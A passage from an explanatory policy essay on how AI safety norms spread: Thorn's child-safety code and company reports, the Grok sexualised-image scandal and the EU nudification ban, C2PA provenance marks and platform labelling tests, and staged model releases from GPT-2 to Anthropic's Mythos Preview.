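Every signatory promised to publish its progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended a report every three months, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed, as Portnoff recorded in an early progress report for Thorn. The other eight, including all six dominant developers, chose to report once a year.

Portnoff and Simpson's (2025) first annual report in *Safety by Design* covers April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn did not check any of the companies' statements. Google said it wrote more than 19,000 hostile test prompts and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024. Anthropic, whose models did not produce images, detected 859 uploads of abuse material and reported all of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Civitai counted 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on sexualising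 children and took down 282 models that could produce abuse material.

Companies could also let Thorn list what they had promised but not yet done. The report includes such lists for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral, but not for any dominant developer. Readers can learn, for example, that Civitai did not test new models for this danger before hosting them and that Metaphysic had done only two trial runs of stress-testing. They have no such information about Google or OpenAI, and the small firms look worse partly because they disclosed more.

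When Civitai signed the child safety principles, some of its pages showed sexually suggestive images of what appeared to be young girls, according to NBC News' *Top AI companies commit to child safety principles*. In October 2024, Civitai and Metaphysic both told Thorn that they had made no progress in three months because of other priorities, which for Metaphysic included raising money (Thorn, 2025).

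Thorn's influence on practice is clearest at OpenAI, which told Portnoff and Simpson that it runs Thorn's detection software on user uploads and model outputs. Thorn sells that software, so its interest in the norm is commercial as well as charitable. Mistral's answers point to the influence of the EU's AI Act. Mistral had endorsed adding child-safety sections to its model documentation and marking its output, but a year later it was still waiting for the Act's final details before it added the sections and decided how to mark the output.

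Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) found that model-sharing sites and search engines did not consistently test uploads or remove nudify tools from their results.

### The White House commitments

The American government extended the norm to adults. In May 2024 the White House called on companies to act against image-based sexual abuse, which includes intimate images of adults who did not consent as well as images of children. The White House (2024) announced the resulting commitments on 12 September. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to safeguard their training data, to stress-test their models to prevent them from producing such images, and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages for others to use, made only the first promise.

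| Company | Safety by Design, 2024 | White House commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Google, Meta | Yes | No |
| Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic, Mistral AI, Stability AI | Yes | No |
| Adobe, Cohere | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No |

The announcement mentioned Google and Meta, but for other work, such as Google's changes to its search engine and Meta's ban on promoting nudify apps. Google, Meta and Amazon had all agreed to a broader set of White House commitments on AI in 2023 (The 19th, 2024), so they did not object to such commitments in general. Cohere was the only small developer to make the 2024 promises about models, and it did so alongside much larger companies, at the government's request.

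### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed neither code. It did have a policy. Its terms of use prohibited sexualising children and depicting real people in a pornographic manner.

On 29 December 2025, X, the social network that Musk also owns, added a feature for altering photographs with xAI's chatbot Grok. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok had published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this took nine days.

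The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced a larger estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days, and AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised. That scales up to about 3 million images, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. The figure for children is based on only about a hundred sampled images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

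The total of 3 million includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and some of the pictures may show adults who asked for them or people who do not exist. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the analysis did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, so the total does not show how many people were undressed against their will. But there were many real victims. Grok turned one schoolgirl's selfie, taken before school, into a picture of her in a bikini, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026).

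X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. xAI argued that payment would make abusers easier to identify, while the British prime minister's office objected that it made unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images on X to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people after that.

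Governments were acting at the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok around 10 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI on 14 January. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

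### xAI's account, and why the norm did not hold

Musk defended Grok by saying that it makes images only when users ask for them and is meant to refuse anything illegal in the country concerned. He said xAI would fix the fault if a user tricked Grok into producing something illegal. He warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 14 January he wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

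Musk's statement about minors can be true even if the estimate of 23,000 is correct, because the estimate includes children in swimwear and underwear. Holding the user responsible is normal for software. Nobody expects photo-editing software to check whether the person in a picture agreed to the edit, and several voice-cloning startups only ask users to tick a box. But using photo-editing software takes skill and time, and the software does not publish the result. Trickery is also a poor explanation for so many images, most of which must have come from simple requests.

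Musk's reactions also suggest that two norms were involved. He denied that Grok had made naked images of children, and nobody at xAI defended such images. Yet when users began putting adults in bikinis, Musk reposted such pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. If people who break a norm usually offer denials or excuses, the norm about children was strong even at xAI, while the norm about adults had little influence there until the outcry. Almost everyone agrees that sexual images of children are wrong, but far fewer people had agreed that a developer must stop its users from making a sexualised picture of a real adult. Only five developers backed the one code that included a promise to work on that.

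The codes also gave nobody power over a company that had not signed. Thorn could publish a signatory's shortcomings only with the signatory's permission, and xAI lost nothing by not signing. It may even have gained, because it sold Grok as less restricted than its competitors and in August 2025 had added a "spicy" setting for sexual video. Grok became more distinctive as other developers refused such requests more strictly.

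Signing the Thorn code might not have changed much. Sixteen months after Meta signed it, unauthorised celebrity chatbots on its apps were producing pictures of the stars in lingerie. The pictures were of adults, so they did not breach the code, but they show that the promise about children did little to protect anyone else.

The scandal and the official threats came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The best evidence that the threats had an effect is xAI's remedy. Besides the general limit on editing, X said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in the countries where that is illegal. A company that had accepted the norm would have had no reason to vary the restriction by country.

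### The Take It Down Act and the EU ban

The United States already had a relevant law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic AI-made images. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. But platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, so the duty did not bind X during the Grok episode. The Act also regulates only publication and does not cover how developers build image generators. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, which excludes most pictures of people in bikinis.

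European law had a similar gap. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued for a ban because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how these images spread on platforms. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 did not change the list of prohibited practices. After the Grok scandal, the Council, which represents the member states, added a ban to its version on 13 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Slaughter and May (2026) reported that the European Parliament did the same about two weeks later. Given this timing, the scandal is a far better explanation for the ban than any startup's example.

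The EU ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Under the terms quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the ban also covers general-purpose products, because providers may not put a system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against such output. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban gives toolmakers a duty that the Partnership on AI's framework had left to creators and publishers, though only for sexual images.

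On a plain reading, "intimate parts" would not cover many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but says legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure. It adds that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

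Enforcement has barely begun. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced formal requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about what they do to keep nudification apps off their services. Google and Meta had promised Thorn in 2024 that they would remove such tools when people use them on pictures of children. They now have to answer to a regulator that can fine them.

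## Marking AI-made media with its origin

The EU law that bans nudification tools also requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Small organisations were attaching proof of origin to photographs and videos years before any law required it. A startup can apply a consent rule to its own customers without anyone's help, but a mark has no effect until other companies' software reads it. It matters most that the large platforms where people see the media read it.

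### How the marks work

The most detailed kind of mark is signed metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose marks go by the brand name Content Credentials. An image generator that follows the standard works roughly like this:

1. The generator writes a record of which tool made the file and whether it used AI.
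2. It computes a hash, a short number derived from the picture data, and adds it to the record. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.
3. It signs the record with a private cryptographic key and attaches a certificate that names the company holding the key.
4. Anyone's software can later check the signature, recompute the hash and see whether the two hashes match.
5. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers back to the old one.

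A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the picture since, but the picture may still be misleading, because a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance from authenticity, which is whether the content truthfully represents real events.

Anyone can delete the whole metadata record, though journalists sometimes call it tamperproof. As *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out, a screenshot is enough to lose it, and platforms that do not support the standard may strip it from uploads. A file without a record might therefore be a real photograph from an old phone or a fake whose record was removed.

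An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID changes pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. OpenAI now puts both metadata and a watermark in its images, because metadata carries more information and a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. A detector can find only the watermarks it was designed for. OpenAI's public checker for images and audio recognises only the output of OpenAI's own tools, so a negative result does not mean that a person made the file.

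Visible marks are either logos in the picture or labels that a platform displays next to it.

| Mark | What it survives | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Copying the file, and editing in software that supports the standard | Screenshots, and platforms that strip metadata |
| Invisible watermark | Screenshots and ordinary compression, in most cases | Heavy editing or a deliberate attack |
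| Visible logo | Uploads and screenshots | Cropping, or a logo-removal service |
| Platform label | Viewing on the same platform | Downloading the file and posting it elsewhere |

### Truepic, WITNESS, Adobe and Microsoft

The human rights group WITNESS was working on ways to show the origin of media before AI fakes were common. In the early 2010s, it and the Guardian Project, which writes software for activists, developed a phone app that attached signed details of time and place to a video so that it could serve as evidence. Truepic, an American startup that began in 2016, sold software based on a similar idea. The software signed photographs as people took them, and insurers used it to check claims.

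Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019 with Twitter and the New York Times. Microsoft was meanwhile working with the BBC and other news organisations on a way for publishers to certify their media. The two efforts came together in February 2021, when Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA.

Truepic was the only startup among the six founders. It contributed a working product and experience signing pictures inside a phone. Adobe contributed Photoshop, free software tools and a recruitment campaign, and Microsoft contributed cryptography research. WITNESS pressed the group to consider people the system might harm, such as activists who film abuses and can't safely reveal where they were.

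These early efforts mostly aimed to prove that photographs were real. Truepic also helped extend the method to AI output. Truepic (2023) says it worked with the MIT Media Lab to sign more than thirty AI-generated videos, and with the studio Revel.ai on what it calls the first transparent deepfake, though this account is a press release. Adobe launched its Firefly image generator with Content Credentials in March 2023, and Microsoft promised them for its own image generator two months later, so large companies were marking AI output at about the same time as the startup.

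Truepic influenced Adobe and Microsoft as a partner, a closer relationship than when firms simply copy another firm's rule. But both companies already had their own projects, and a standard could plausibly have emerged without Truepic, though it would have had far fewer users without Adobe or Microsoft.

Even those two companies could not make the marks useful on their own. In its 2021 essay on its ethics pledge, D-ID called a watermark "close to useless" unless the main platforms read it. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the platforms are critical to this norm because it cannot achieve its purpose without them. Even if many startups signed every video they made, viewers on Instagram would see no difference unless Meta chose to display the signatures.

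### Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon join

None of these four companies joined C2PA's steering committee until 2024, three years after its founding. Google joined in February, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. OpenAI had therefore been a member for two years by May 2026, when The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* describes it as formally joining.

The companies' reasons were mostly about users. In September 2024, Google's *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* said people should be able to find out how content was made and changed, and that this required partners because content travels between platforms. OpenAI said it wanted to help people recognise what its tools had made. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said in February 2024 that users had told the company they appreciated transparency about AI. At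 the time, Meta was building software to read C2PA marks and simpler ones so it could label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe and others, according to a statement quoted in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Amazon began attaching Content Credentials to images from its Titan generator.

Users presumably liked transparency in 2021 too, so their wishes do not explain why all four companies joined within eight months. Since 2021, image generators had become much more convincing and governments had got involved. In July 2023 Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon promised the White House that they would develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images. In 2024, a year of major elections, the EU adopted its AI Act, which included a duty to mark. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that technology companies made the marking system part of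 their answer to regulators who wanted safeguards. The existing standard gave the four companies a convenient way to keep their promise, but government pressure better explains the timing.

The Partnership on AI, a gatekeeper, may also have helped. Its representative Claire Leibowicz said in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that the Partnership's framework on synthetic media had helped spur adoption of C2PA. She was crediting her own organisation and speaking to an initiative that Adobe had started.

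SynthID is a safeguard that spread from a large AI developer to other companies, including a startup. Google designed it, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Kakao, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the voice startup ElevenLabs as partners in its use.

### Tests with marked files

Social media companies also promised to label AI content. In May 2024 TikTok became the first to agree to do so by reading Content Credentials (Fortune, 2024). LinkedIn, Meta and Pinterest announced similar plans. Since October 2025, journalists and researchers have tested such promises by uploading AI-made files and looking for labels.

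The Washington Post confirmed that a video from OpenAI's Sora carried Content Credentials, then posted it to eight platforms. All eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was fake, but it did so in a description that viewers had to click to open, and it didn't mention AI. One video is a very small sample, but this one should have been easy to identify as AI-made because its metadata included the words "Created using Generative AI".

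The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a larger test. Over three weeks it made 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and described labelling as a work in progress. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on the standard, said many platforms read the marks but sometimes use them only internally.

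When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

Part of the problem came from the AI generators. Meta sat on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to add Content Credentials to Meta AI's output. It used a simpler, unsigned metadata field instead. IPTC (2026), the press standards body that maintains the field, reported that Instagram recognised some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

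The most recent test had the widest range of generators. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube received only the eight videos. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads:

- Instagram labelled 14 of 17;
- TikTok labelled 10 of 17;
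- X labelled 7 of 17;
- YouTube labelled 5 of 8.

Of the 17 files, 15 carried signals that ordinary checking tools could detect, so missing marks do not explain most of the labelling failures. Which company's tool made the file mattered more. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, but they labelled only one of seven uploads from the Chinese video company Kling AI.

| Test | Uploads | Labelled |
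|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169, or 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files on 5 platforms | 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on 4 platforms | 36 of 59, or 61% |

Labelling has probably improved. Instagram labelled 14% of test files in March and 82% in September, a rise that is hard to attribute to luck. However, the figures are not strictly comparable, because the two tests used different files and the September test included at most two from each tool.

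Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could, to see which marks had survived. The platforms had removed most of the metadata, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checkers look for generally survived, which supports OpenAI's case for using a watermark as a backup. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. On the other platforms, a person who downloads a labelled fake and reposts it elsewhere usually passes on less evidence of its origin than the original file had.

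### Legal duties in the EU and California

The EU now requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the dates. From 2 August 2026, providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. Providers of generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

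Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission, companies that don't sign must instead prove to national authorities that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November 2026, the Commission's list had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Synthesia (European Commission, 2026). Amazon, Apple, xAI and TikTok had not signed. Adobe, Truepic and D-ID were also missing, so a company's absence from the list is weak evidence of its attitude to marking.

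Google signed reluctantly in July, having objected in comments on the second draft that many provisions were disproportionate or lacked a clear basis in the Act. When it signed, Massin warned that overlapping labels could confuse people. Reinisch (2026) expressed the same worry in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. The worry is reasonable, but Google and Meta were also trying to limit their own obligations.

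The EU's AI Act has extended marking beyond images and sound to text. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that Anthropic would watermark text from future Claude models to comply with the Act. By late August, the EU's AI Office had not taken action against any company for violating it.

The EU rules do less about the platforms. The AI Act exempts people who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity, which may cover a large share of social media users. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks, but does not require them. The code's rule on keeping existing metadata, quoted by IPTC (2026), covers files that a signatory's AI system takes in and transforms. As worded, the rule does not cover a social network that strips metadata while compressing an ordinary upload.

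California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to solving the problem that D-ID described. Legislators delayed the law until 2 August 2026 to align it with the EU's rules, according to the National Law Review. Since then, providers of generators with more than a million monthly users have had to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible mark, and provide a free detection tool, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). OpenAI previewed its public checker in May 2026, less than three months before the deadline, so the law may have hastened it.

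From 1 January 2027 the California law also applies to platforms with more than two million monthly users. They will have to detect provenance data, show users whether AI made or altered the content, and let users inspect the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. The law also bars platforms from knowingly removing the data where keeping it is technically feasible. It will cover camera makers from 2028. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation. Total penalties could be large for a platform that handles millions of posts, though only public authorities can sue.

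### Membership and the marks that users see

People who want to deceive others have a motive to remove a mark before posting, so tests with intact files make marking look more effective than it is. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts in late August 2026, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump" as well as terms about AI. They examined 500 by hand and found 75 deepfakes, which they defined as realistic fakes that a viewer could take for genuine.

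Of the 43 deepfakes found under the political and safety terms, only 14 had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from a fifth to a half. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fakery, so they may have missed the most convincing deepfakes. Those with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

Some labels are also easy to miss. About 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. TikTok and X showed all of theirs directly.

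The platforms have some reason to be cautious about labelling. When Meta labelled pictures "made with AI", creators who had made only minor edits complained loudly. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research finding that engagement can fall when a post carries an AI label, which gives both creators and platforms a commercial reason to avoid labels. Other studies they cite found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading fakes that have no label, so labelling only some fakes may do harm.

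C2PA membership has been a poor predictor of whether a platform labels AI-made media. In Indicator's March test, LinkedIn, owned by C2PA co-founder Microsoft, tied for first place, while Instagram came last although its owner sat on the steering committee. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, as reported in The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Two months later, it labelled neither of the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with OpenAI's tools. X labelled both, even though it had left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the company.

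## Releasing a model in stages

Staged release governs who gets a model and when, whereas rules on consent, sexual images and provenance govern what people do with a model once they have it. The developer first releases a weaker version, or lets a few chosen users try the full one, and watches what happens before going further. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when it was a research lab with roughly a hundred staff.

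### GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in readable prose, though it often needed several attempts and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the parameter values needed to run it.

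OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the reasons. People might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also said it was not sure the decision was right.

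OpenAI had no release schedule at first. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI recast its position as a "staged release" only in May, three months after the announcement. The four versions came out over nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

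Before releasing each larger version, OpenAI considered how easily people could use it to write coherent text, how soon others would publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already out. It also shared the unpublished models with outside partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the output, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon studied the models' biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the output.

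In one Cornell survey, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. When Cornell later scored credibility by model size, the 355-million-parameter version got 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final gain as a reason to publish the full model. That reasoning is a little too convenient, because a developer who compares each model only with the one before can reach almost any level of risk in small steps.

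The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. This showed that extremists could use the model, but not that any had. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI did not think was good enough. If 100 of 10,000 posts were synthetic and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

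OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have prevented misuse, or there may have been little to prevent. It is hard to tell which, because there was no release of the same model without a delay to compare with.

### The critics and the reply

Many researchers disliked the decision. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at NVIDIA, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists' attempts to reproduce its work. OpenAI had also briefed journalists before most researchers could examine anything, and the press described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI's announcement didn't use the word "dangerous", but the word still appeared in The Verge's headline when the full model came out: *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

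Publicity certainly helped OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft in July. But it is less convincing as the motive for the staged release, because nearly a year before the release began, OpenAI had predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published.

The strongest objection was that others could replicate the model. In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had published a full-size model. Two days later two Brown University graduates published one, after using about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay had therefore kept a full-size model from the public for about six months. OpenAI replied that it had asked only for time. It could also publish more later, but it could not recall weights that people had downloaded. By November others had released larger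 models, and OpenAI said it was releasing its full model mainly to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

### Who copied it

The first organisations to copy OpenAI were small. Hugging Face, then a startup making conversational software, withheld the large version of a dialogue model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that generated fake news to help researchers learn to detect it. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, explaining that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. That size was an arbitrary safety cut-off, so AI21's use of it is strong evidence that its peers influenced the decision.

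Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had tried to replicate the full model, also decided not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's next model.

The dominant developers responded less visibly. Google's subsidiary DeepMind discussed GPT-2 and the importance of publication norms, which was endorsement at most. The Partnership on AI, the gatekeeper that later wrote the synthetic media framework, held a dinner with OpenAI about publication norms and began a joint project. Its six recommendations, published in 2021, asked researchers, laboratory heads and conferences to consider and disclose the possible harms of their work. This norm was broader and much softer than holding a model back.

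Some academics wanted a stricter form of staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. No such board appeared.

### Interfaces and open weights

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently from GPT-2. In June 2020 it let approved developers send text to the model over the internet and receive replies, but kept the weights on its own servers. A company that does this can charge by the word, as well as watch for misuse, cut off customers and enforce usage rules like those OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published in 2022.

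OpenAI gave three reasons for the interface. Revenue would pay for its research, few outsiders could run so large a model themselves, and an interface would make it easier to respond to misuse. Commerce seems the best explanation, since fear of misuse alone would not explain why OpenAI licensed the model to Microsoft that September. Interface-only access then became normal for the most capable models. Any company that wants to sell access to an expensive model has reason to keep its weights private, even if GPT-2's release had no influence on it.

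Google withheld more than OpenAI did. It described its chatbot Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but offered the public only a restricted test of LaMDA in August 2022. By then, two of the researchers behind these models, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left to start their own chatbot company. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a startup if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. The timing fits Dean's concern about reputation, because by early 2023 looking slow had become more embarrassing for Google than releasing a chatbot that made mistakes, though one could also argue that a second chatbot adds little danger once the first is out.

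Other developers went the opposite way:

- **Meta** began cautiously. In May 2022 it published small versions of its OPT language model and gave the largest only to researchers who applied. It tried a similar restriction with LLaMA in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. That July it let almost anyone download Llama 2. Mark Zuckerberg later explained that Meta did not make its living by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. This was commercial strategy too, for a company with a different business.
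- **Stability AI** planned a short staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, with a hosted version before the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Open weights also suited a startup that needed users quickly and had no established product to protect.
- **BigScience**, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, published its 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in July 2022. Its motive was open science. It answered the fear of misuse with a licence that prohibited harmful uses, although nobody can easily enforce a licence on a downloaded file. Hugging Face, which had copied OpenAI's restraint in 2019, coordinated the project.

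The leaks also showed that staged release works only as long as everyone who receives the weights early keeps them private.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to fix what flaws they could before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model in the meantime.

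*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. Fear of misuse explains this restriction better than it explains most of the earlier cases. Anthropic could point to particular flaws that software makers then had to patch, whereas OpenAI was worried in 2019 about spam that might be sent in the future. The independent developer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The restriction also had commercial benefits. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay, and the announcement was strong publicity for the model.

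Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with American officials at the time, but there is no sign that they ordered the restriction. In October 2026 the company moved to a standing system in which security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access.

### The June 2026 executive order and GPT-5.6

The government's own plan nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to object. He reportedly worried that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

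Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, with the window for early government access cut from 90 days to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", a status that the director of the National Security Agency decides with the help of classified tests of hacking ability;
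- give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model;
- choose those trusted partners together with the government.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, as Lawfare reported.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newly released Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. Anthropic then disabled both for everybody, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), which also reports the controls. On 26 June the department sent a letter letting some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July.

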